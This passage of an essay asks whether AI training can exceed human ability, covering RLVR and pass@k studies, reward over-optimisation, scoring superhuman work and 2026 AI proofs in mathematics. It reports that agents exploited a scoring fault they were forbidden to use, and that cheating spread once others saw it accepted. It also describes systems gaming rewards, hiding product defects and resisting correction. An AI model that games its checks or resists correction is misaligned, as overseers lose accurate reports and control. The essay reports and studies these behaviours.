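Here μ is the rate of facts seen once, α and β are the lowest and highest chances that a frontier statement is true, and ρ is the share of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier and are almost certainly false. With μ = 20%, α = 10%, β = 50% and ρ = 40%, discoveries make up 1.2% to 10% of the output. For each discovery, the model also produces one to nine false frontier statements, so the discoveries are of little use unless somebody can test them.

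These results count against the idea that a model can only repeat what people have written. But a new formula made from known elements falls far short of a new concept, and the results leave open whether Lerchner's abstraction barrier exists.

*Unsatz* (2026) comes closer to Zahavy's question. It gives AI agents 80 artificial worlds with hidden laws, lets them buy experiments, and tests whether the programs they write can predict new results. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while seven other models each solved between 17 and 24. In 268 of the 490 failures, the agent had collected enough data. When the researchers fitted the unknown numbers in the correct form of the law to the agent's own experiments, the resulting law passed the tests. These agents had failed to think of the right form, the step that Zahavy says models cannot take.

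The best model still took that step in 60% of the worlds, so models do not seem wholly incapable of it. But some of the hidden laws may resemble ones scientists already use, which would make them easier to guess. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) points out that such tests could also help explain a lack of progress in real physics. If AI could find simple theories in artificial worlds, or rediscover old ones without having read about them, but still produced no comparable advance in real physics, the remaining theories might be too complicated or too hard to test for anyone to find easily.

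### How RLVR changes the odds

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a right answer usually earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and training favours answers that score above their group's average. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the usual formula for how strongly each answer counts:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

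If one answer in eight is right, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If seven are right, each gets only +0.38, so a rare success influences training much more than a routine one.

If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens on exactly the problems that would extend the model's abilities. If the model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, about 15% of its groups of eight will contain a right answer. If its chance is one in 10,000, fewer than one group in 1,000 will.

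This raises the possibility that RLVR only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance on each of 100 problems, and training turns it into a model that always solves 70 of them and never solves the other 30:

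| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 70% |
| 8 | 15% | 70% |
| 64 | 73% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants an answer on the first attempt. But it no longer solves 30 problems that the base model could solve, given many attempts and a way to recognise the right answer.

### Do base models already contain the answers?

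Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on problems in mathematics, programming and image interpretation. The trained models solved more problems of every type when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics test Minerva, the largest base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% at the first attempt but fell steadily within 256 attempts.

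Yue and colleagues also checked whether the trained model's solutions were new. The base model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could. For two competition problems, they measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, and found that the base model was already likely to write such answers. They concluded that current RLVR had added no fundamentally new reasoning. Fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's worked solutions did add some, since it raised success at every number of attempts.

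Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, asked which particular questions a model gains or loses. They allowed both versions of each model thousands of attempts at most questions and counted a question as solved if one attempt succeeded. These are some of their results:

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Newly solved | No longer solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
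| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

ProRL's developers designed it to keep a model exploring through an unusually long period of RL, so if short training were the whole explanation, the model should have gained more solvable questions than it lost. Wu and colleagues also found that coverage of two mathematics tests rose partway through training and then fell below its starting level.

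Some of these gains and losses are luck. If both versions have a 1 in 8,192 chance of solving a question on each attempt, each will solve it within 8,192 attempts about 63% of the time, and nearly half the time only one of them will. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses, not 48 against 175. The imbalance is much smaller in the 14-billion-parameter model.

Even when RLVR doesn't enable a model to solve any new questions, it can make the model much more useful in practice. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised first-attempt success from 12% to 96%, although the model reached 100% both before and after training when given 2,048 attempts.

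### Lucky answers

Pass@k gives credit for a right answer even when the reasoning behind it is bad. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that this weakness explains why base models catch up. Answers to the AIME, an American mathematics competition that all these studies used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would hit the right answer within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

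Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. They used a second language model to judge the reasoning and confirmed with manual checks that its judgments were reliable. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

A verifier that checks only answers can still improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts reason correctly, and these reach the right answer 90% of the time, while faulty attempts reach it 20% of the time. If a right answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.41. Correctly reasoned attempts average 0.49 above that and faulty ones 0.21 below, so training favours correct reasoning. This argument requires the model to reason correctly at least occasionally, so it does not explain how a completely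 new method would first appear.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the base model's successful answers to the hardest questions it could solve on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of 25 questions, they found at least one answer with sound reasoning. On AIME problems, they found one for five of the six questions they could judge. Guessing also cannot explain the results in programming, where base models still overtook trained ones even though each answer had to pass a set of tests. Lucky guesses probably exaggerate the base models' success on competition problems with short numerical answers, but they don't explain the whole pattern.

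Wen and colleagues mention two other studies with conflicting findings. One reported better results from RLVR at up to 1,024 attempts, especially on recent programming problems. In the other, new patterns of reasoning appeared even though coverage fell.

### Making unreachable problems reachable

Cai and colleagues tried to change the result by choosing the training problems more carefully. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem, repeated this three times, and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed to solve them. They picked ten problems that the model could solve only after more than 32 attempts, and ten that were slightly too hard for it. A teacher wrote worked solutions to these problems, and the model studied them before ordinary RLVR on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They ran this cycle three times, measuring again each time, so the problems got harder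 as the model improved.

Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average success within 256 attempts on three mathematics tests rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lowered it by 0.5 points. Two of the tests were AIME exams, so lucky guesses could have raised the scores, though they would have helped the base models too.

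The method works by giving the model a few successes to build on. Good teachers are easy to find for mathematics at this level. A system that had surpassed every human expert would have to learn without a teacher or, as Forethought suggests, get worked solutions from a copy of itself that had much longer to think.

### What depends on the training recipe

Losing solvable problems seems to be a fault of particular methods. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same mathematics collection, once with RLVR and once with fine-tuning. The RLVR model solved 41% of the Minerva problems at the first attempt and 55% within 256 attempts. The fine-tuned model solved 36% at the first attempt and 67% within 256. A developer could use both methods, as Cai and colleagues did, to try to get the advantages of each.

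Whether an ability lies beyond the base model is also a matter of degree. A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so in principle RLVR always raises the odds of something the model could already have written. But an answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance is out of reach in practice, so raising its chance to one in ten effectively creates an ability, even if some would call it sharpening.

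Sharpening can also make new multi-step problems solvable. Suppose a problem needs five steps, and a base model has a 2% chance of getting each one right. It will solve the whole problem about three times in a billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises the chance for each step to 70%, the chance of solving the whole problem becomes 17%, and the model can start to learn from it through RLVR. A model could in principle improve a great deal this way without ever being rewarded for something it had almost no chance of doing.

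To keep improving, a system needs tasks of the right difficulty, and people can't write them indefinitely once it is better than they are. Yang and colleagues describe methods in which one model sets tasks and another solves them, but the tasks help only if they stay varied, solvable and relevant. If the solver, task-setter and judge all learn together, they may adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stagnates or falls. AlphaZero avoided this problem because its opponent improved with it and the rules of the game determined the winner.

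The need for some early success looks more like a general limit. Any method that learns only from final results learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails in the same way. Developers can get around this with hints, partial credit or easier versions of the problem, but each of these requires a person or program that can identify which steps lead toward a solution. Multi-step proofs and programs offer many opportunities for this kind of help, but a new scientific concept may offer few if its parts are useless until they are all in place.

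How far current methods can extend a model's abilities is still uncertain, because the RLVR comparisons used models with at most 32 billion parameters and modest amounts of training. The AI proofs of 2026 show that much larger systems can produce results that no human text contained, but not how much of that ability was already present, at very low probability, after pretraining. Researchers could find out by giving a large base model and its trained version the same unsolved problems, a proof checker and enough attempts to see whether the base model eventually solves as many.

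## Can work better than any human's be scored reliably?

Reinforcement learning can give a system endless practice, but practice helps only if better work gets a higher score. Suppose a model designs thousands of footbridges, and one is lighter and stronger than anything an engineer has built. If a panel of engineers gives both this design and a competent one 9 out of 10, training won't favour the better design. If the panel distrusts its odd shape and gives it 6, training makes such designs rarer. In both cases the limit is the panel's judgement rather than a shortage of data, since the model has already produced a superhuman design.

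A load test can show which of two designs is stronger, whatever engineers think of them. Whether training can go far beyond human ability therefore depends partly on how many kinds of work have a similar test that doesn't rely on human judgment.

### Where scores come from

| Source of reward | What it can miss | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether the formal statement means what people intended | Usually fast, though hard proofs can run out of time |
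| Software tests | Faults that no test covers | Seconds to hours |
| Measured outcomes | Effects that nobody measured, and other causes of the result | Moments in a game, years in medicine |
| Learned reward model | Anything it failed to learn about people's preferences | Almost instant |
| Written rubric, applied by a language model | Qualities the rubric leaves out | Seconds |
| Human opinion | Merits and mistakes that the judges cannot see | Minutes to days |

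The top three rows run from most to least reliable. Measured outcomes are often closer to what people want than software tests are, but a test gives the same program the same result every time. The other three sources all depend on human judgement, and their order of reliability varies with the task. For example, a rubric can be more reliable than a hurried opinion but less reliable than a careful one.

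Even a proof checker cannot confirm that someone translated a theorem correctly from ordinary language, as Yang and colleagues point out. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal version mistakenly says "two odd numbers". The checker will accept a proof of this trivial statement.

Some training methods reward a model for being confident, or for giving the answer that most of its attempts reach, without using an outside judge. If 60 of 100 attempts contain the same mistake, rewarding agreement makes the mistake more common. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which training by majority vote helped at first and then collapsed. Such methods can make a model more consistent, but they can't detect when its most likely answer is wrong.

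### Software that passes its tests

Programming is one of the fields where reinforcement learning has worked best, but the scores used there are still far from perfect. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three widely used open-source projects to review 296 software changes written by AI. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and nearly all had passed the automatic tests of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The reviewers weren't told whether a person or a machine had written each change.

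The reviewers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. This figure allows for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others failed to fix the problem or broke other parts of the program.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt, without the chance human programmers usually get to respond to comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The models are also old now. In METR's smaller study from the year before, *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of tasks, but none of the changes METR reviewed by hand was ready to use.

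Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. A model trained on them would learn to avoid good solutions. In METR's sample, reviewers found that the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one of 27 problems.

### Pushing a model against a learned reward

Where no test exists, developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when another model is trained to score highly on the reward model. Human judges would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most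 of those choices. They then optimised a language model to score highly on a proxy and used the gold model to measure the true quality of its answers.

They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. With both methods, the proxy's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. These formulas fitted the true score, *R*:

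Best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here *d* measures how far the model's answers have moved from where they started. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Roughly, α is how fast true quality improves at first, and β is how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the formula gives:

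| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Choosing from more answers helps up to about 64. Beyond that, the search increasingly finds answers whose proxy scores are too high, and the answer with the highest proxy score out of 60,000 is only slightly better than one picked at random. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data generally led to better true scores.

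Some training methods skip the separate reward model and learn directly from people's preferences, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits those methods too.

A flawed reward doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy gave every answer two points too many, it would still rank them correctly and do no harm. The damage comes from errors that favour the kinds of answer optimisation finds. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, had a learned judge pick from thousands of small programs without running them. In a language with six commands, the quality of its picks peaked at around 512 candidates and then collapsed. In a richer language, a weak judge's picks merely stopped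 improving, and a stronger judge's were still improving at 4,096 candidates.

In other cases true quality falls almost from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on a small test fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, while its reward went up. By the end, on a larger test of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers were also 86 words longer on average and sounded more like a lawyer's, with more citations and legal jargon.

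More human feedback postpones the decline, but at a steep price. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where *M* is the number of comparisons people have made and *K* is the KL divergence that developers allow. If *K* is small, the model hasn't moved far enough to use all the feedback. If *K* is much larger than log *M*, further optimisation mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes. When data is the limit, doubling the improvement means raising *M* to the fourth power, from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

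The formula covers only one round of training from a fixed starting point, so it doesn't rule out reaching superintelligence through human preferences. Developers can collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and train again. This helps less each time, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), and it still requires people who can tell which of two superhuman answers is better.

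### Cheating that spreads among agents

AI agents working in teams often build on each other's work, so a fault in the scoring can affect many of them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents (each agent was one session in which a model submitted work). The agents received programming problems whose automatic scoring had a fault that prevented honest solutions from passing. Their instructions forbade them to exploit the fault and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In most experiments, agents could also see teammates' earlier submissions and whether the system had accepted them.

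| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, before any work was visible | 33% |
| After seeing only honest work | 4% |
| After seeing a cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

The 33% in the second row was mostly due to one sentence, which told agents that the system accepted any work that passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents in a similar position cheated.

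The last row is the most worrying for anyone who hopes better checking will solve the problem. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw those cheats copied them. Catching a cheat keeps it from earning a reward, but if it stays in the shared record, other agents can still learn from it.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents gave warnings, 12% of all agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In smaller teams, warnings were much less effective if the cheat was labelled as accepted by the system. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated when the cheat had this label, compared with 20% when it didn't. Genewein and colleagues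 suggest using AI whistleblowers to police other agents, but the whistleblowers may have to act before the system accepts the work, or be able to reverse its decision.

The effect depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, whereas every OpenAI model tested was more likely to cheat after seeing one. About 80% of the agents were a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Most experiments also began with a planted cheat, and all used programming problems with the same kind of fault, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work.

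None of these agents was being trained. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but a fresh agent working from their notes was barely more likely to cheat than usual. Vaid leaves open whether the effect would last longer if developers trained the next model on work that the system had accepted, though it might.

### Can judges keep up?

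A judge can probably be useful without being as capable as the system it judges, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,633 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works. A judge also doesn't need to know the best possible answer, because training only requires it to tell which of several attempts is better.

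This advantage disappears when checking an answer requires as much insight as finding it, or when nobody can check it without waiting. Reddy and Karmakar give the example of claiming that a drug target is promising. No one knows how to state such a claim in a form a proof checker could check, and a clinical trial takes years.

An imperfect judge can still be useful if developers generate more attempts. Reddy and Karmakar analysed a simple case in which true quality and the judge's scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ between them. Choosing the attempt the judge scores highest then brings, on average, ρ times the gain of choosing the best attempt. With ρ = 0.5, it takes about 31 attempts to match what a perfect judge achieves with 4, and about 2,800 to match 16. In this case, a worse judge means more attempts are needed, but adding attempts never lowers the average quality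 of the one chosen.

Real judges didn't follow this rule closely, so the correlation alone is a poor guide to how well a judge will work. In the richer programming language, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only a third as much as a perfect judge when choosing from 4,096 programs. A language model judging ordinary code had a correlation of 0.12, yet it achieved about three quarters as much as a perfect judge when choosing from 32 attempts, because it was good at picking out the best attempts.

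AI can also do some of the judging, and better models seem to make better judges. Reddy and Karmakar had two Claude models assess programs without running them, then ran the programs to see which worked. When the number of programs to choose from rose from 2 to 32, the weaker judge's performance fell from 84% to 73% of a perfect judge's, while the stronger judge's fell from about 86% to 82%, a drop that could be due to chance. If better models continued to make better judges, judges could improve along with the systems they judged.

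It may not continue on harder problems. These were short programming exercises that the models mostly solved anyway, and a judge built from the same kind of model as the worker may miss the same mistakes. A judge can also be wrong about attempts that aren't deliberate cheating. When the weaker judge scored 32 ordinary attempts at a problem, its largest overestimate averaged 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. A system trained hard enough on that judge's scores could learn to produce mostly overrated attempts.

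A weak supervisor can sometimes train a much stronger model, too. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, a reward model with 12 million parameters improved a language model 500 times its size, with 6 billion. The large model didn't over-optimise any sooner than one with 1.2 billion parameters, but it gained less from the training, probably because it was better to begin with and left less for the reward model to improve. A supervisor may therefore become less useful as the gap between the models widens, even without any deception by the stronger one.

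Developers can also train the stronger model to make its work easier to judge. Reddy and Karmakar cite a 2024 study by Kirchner and others, in which a model that learned to convince a weaker one also produced reasoning that people found easier to check. But a system trained this way may have to give up good ideas that it cannot explain in simple steps. That might rule out some of the work people would most want a superintelligence to do.

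### DeepMind's "evaluation problem"

Genewein and colleagues doubt that scoring can keep pace with systems that improve quickly. Models already reach top scores on benchmarks faster than people can replace them. Above the human level, there are no human solutions to compare with, and people can't examine enough of the work themselves. Strong optimisation also leads systems to behave in ways that a test's designers never expected, and the test is least likely to detect problems in that behaviour.

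They consider two remedies. AI could create new tests automatically, for instance by having one system set problems for another or by having systems compete. But it is hard to choose a manageable number of tests that measure general ability and not just skill at those tests. Alternatively, developers could judge systems by progress towards an open-ended goal such as scientific discovery. That would be much harder to exploit, but discoveries are rare, so feedback would be slow and noisy.

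The problem of scoring superhuman work may be less of an obstacle to building a superintelligence than to recognising one. A developer could train one model using a proof checker for mathematics, tests for programming and laboratory results for chemistry, without needing a single score for general intelligence. The serious difficulty is in fields that have no good score.

Reddy and Karmakar propose basing scores on real outcomes wherever possible. Their system would write its reasoning as a series of claims with probabilities, such as an 80% chance that an alloy will survive 1,000 hours of heat. A second model would predict the outcome and supply an immediate reward. This second model would learn only from real results, as they arrived.

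They tested part of this idea by training a model to write programs. When the reward model was fixed, its scores kept rising while the programs' success when run fell by 90%. When they regularly updated it with the results of running a tenth of the programs, success stayed six times as high as with the fixed one. Updating it with a language model's opinions instead worked less well, so the real results made a difference beyond the updating alone.

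Reddy and Karmakar also report failures of the proposal. Showing a judge a list of its past mistakes made its scoring worse. Correcting its average error made the scores more accurate overall, but the most overrated programs became even more overrated. A program can also be tested within seconds, but if the alloy takes six weeks to test, the system will spend those weeks learning from predictions that may be wrong.

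They also go too far in calling reality a reward that "cannot be gamed, only predicted". Someone still has to choose what to measure, and a capable system might tamper with the instrument or make only claims that are easy to get right.

Yang and colleagues describe the broader move away from human supervision as a ladder with five levels:

- **L0:** People provide an answer or a judgement for each training example.
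- **L1:** Developers build human standards into a reward model or rubric that can score many examples.
- **L2:** Rewards come mainly from other sources, such as test results, reference answers or the model's own confidence.
- **L3:** The system also creates or selects its own tasks, within goals that people set.
- **L4:** The system, its tasks and its rewards all develop together, while people set the aims and safety limits and carry out independent checks.

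The ladder measures how much work people still do, not how reliable the scores are. A proof checker and a model's confidence in its own answers both belong at L2, although the proof checker is the most reliable source of reward available and the model's confidence is among the least reliable. Moving up the ladder is therefore not progress in itself, so Yang and colleagues recommend testing the accuracy of the feedback separately from the system's ability.

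### Stalled or misdirected?

Bad rewards can stop a system from improving, or they can make it more capable at the wrong thing. Only the first is an obstacle to building superintelligence, though people often treat the two as one problem.

The legal-reasoning model got worse at law during training, even as its answers became longer and more impressive. If training in most fields had the same result, no amount of computing power would produce a system that far exceeded people at nearly everything.

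Suppose a company rewards an AI sales agent for revenue. The agent learns to predict what customers want, plan long negotiations and write persuasively. It also learns to hide a product's defects, even though the company wanted honest sales. Its skills are still real and could keep growing past the human level.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that no formal objective fully captures what developers want, and that training never satisfies even the stated objective exactly. With strong enough optimisation, these differences, even if small, could produce a general system that pursues the wrong goals and resists correction. Because nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation would cause this, the paper calls for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

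Maier and colleagues acknowledge that it is disputed whether capable systems would tend to resist correction. But even if they are right, their argument is a reason not to build superintelligence rather than a reason to think it can't be built, because it assumes that training on a flawed objective can produce a very capable system.

The same fault can have either effect. An AI scientist that earns its reward by inventing data stops getting better at chemistry, though it may become very good at inventing data. Developers could tell the difference by testing it on reliably scored problems that were not used in its training. If it improved on those too, its abilities would be growing, however it earned its reward. Cheating alone is poor evidence of a stall. The problems given to Vaid's agents were impossible to pass honestly, so an agent could cheat on one and still be an excellent programmer.

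Companies have strong reasons to fix a stall, because customers won't pay for a model that has stopped getting better. But a company may not notice that a system is misdirected if the results look good. A stall in one field also needn't stop progress in others. A developer with no reliable way to score business strategy can still train a model on mathematics and programming, and hope that some of the skill carries over to strategy.

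## Do superhuman results in mathematics carry over to other fields?

Work in mathematics can be scored more reliably than work in almost any other field, and in 2026 AI surpassed people by a wider margin in mathematics than in anything else outside games. If that ability carries over to fields where scoring is unreliable, developers may not need a good score for everything. Otherwise, they could end up with an AI that is superhuman at mathematics but ordinary at most other work.

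### The record of 2026

In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented a model's attempts at ten research problems and warned that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review. By August, a newer model was solving long-open problems and translating its proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding ten such solutions cost about $2,000 in total. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help.

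On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 math problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026), so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

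Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, and most of the others were general proofs. Each result took about three hours of the computing that a ChatGPT Pro subscriber gets, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer guess is worth $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total comes to about $1,100 to $11,000 per success.

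By one count, 42% of the results had complete Lean certificates, and in November the Xena Project put the share of papers with checkable proof code at about 45%. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had ruined an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Fourteen more papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

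Some of the year's results ended very long searches:

| Problem | First posed | Years open | AI result released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 167 | November |
| Erdős unit distance conjecture | 1946 | 80 | May |
| VP ≠ VNP | Late 1970s | Nearly 50 | November |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | 24 | October |

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It states that all the zeros inside a certain strip lie on its centre line. One of the October papers proved that none lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. As a result, the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most about *x*^(7/8). There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the October result limits the error there to roughly 10²¹, while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10¹².

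The full proof arrived six weeks later. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there is no paper for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

A Lean proof is worth little if it proves the wrong statement, and Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts would still have to check which statement had been proved. They did so within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, and that two independent tools confirmed it proves exactly the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, the standard Lean library, where number theorists had already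 vetted the statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). For a square of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate determinants quickly even for very large squares, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate permanents grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the square.

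### What was new in the Unique Games proof

The Unique Games Conjecture is worth examining closely because a specialist has described what was new in the proof. The conjecture concerns a network of points, each of which needs a label from a fixed list. Every line between two points has a rule that allows only one label at one end for each label at the other.

A tiny example network has three points, A, B and C, each labelled 0, 1 or 2, where counting up from 2 returns to 0. The rules are that B is one more than A, C is one more than B, and A is one more than C. Labelling A as 0, B as 1 and C as 2 satisfies all three. If the last rule instead makes A two more than C, no labelling can satisfy more than two of the rules.

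A computer can easily check whether all the rules in a network can be satisfied at once. It picks a label for one point, follows the rules from there, and tries the next label if they lead to a contradiction. This method doesn't work if even a few rules have to be broken. The computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that, with a long enough list of labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which 99% of the rules can be satisfied from networks in which no more than 1% can. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems that most computer scientists think have no fast solution.

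The conjecture matters for common problems such as splitting a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between them. An algorithm from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, and *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) says the same holds for a whole range of optimisation problems.

Proofs in this area usually write each label in a code that is long but easy to test. With ten labels, the "long code" for label 3 is a table with 1,024 entries, one for every string of ten bits, and each entry gives the third bit of its string. A "noise test" picks a string, flips a few of its bits and compares the entries for the original and altered strings. The table for label 3 passes unless the third bit was flipped, while a table that depended on all ten bits together would fail more often.

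Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, told Aaronson that the model had invented a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. It was neither the long code nor the more compact "short code". She still thinks there may be a proof with a more natural code. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI. It cited earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known impossibility results, and she had to ask OpenAI's Astra model to assemble the main claims from different parts of the text.

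A new code is a stronger example of invention than a new chemical formula made from known elements. But it doesn't settle whether AI can get past Lerchner's abstraction barrier, because mathematics doesn't require forming concepts from raw observation. Nobody knows yet how much of the Riemann hypothesis proof is new. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people valued the problem partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need new mathematics or an unexpected connection. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

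### Does this meet DeepMind's bar within mathematics?

DeepMind's standard for superintelligence covers virtually all fields, but its test can also be applied to a single field by asking whether the system could reliably beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem.

Speed is not an obstacle, because the test allows the system about a year. Most of the October results took hours, and Alpöge worked with Claude for months.

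Difficulty is harder to judge, because nobody has ever put 30,000 coordinated mathematicians on one problem. If 200 specialists had each spent a quarter of their time on the Unique Games Conjecture since 2002, they would have put in 1,200 person-years, compared with 300,000 in DeepMind's test. A problem can therefore stay open for decades even if an organisation of that size could solve it. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence of difficulty, because so many of the best mathematicians had worked on it for so long. Williams notes that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

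The model also made no reported progress on more than 3,600 of its 4,000 problems. That doesn't settle whether it can reliably beat experts, because these were open problems and the model used few resources on each. Nobody knows how many the experts would solve with ten years for each problem, which a fair comparison would require.

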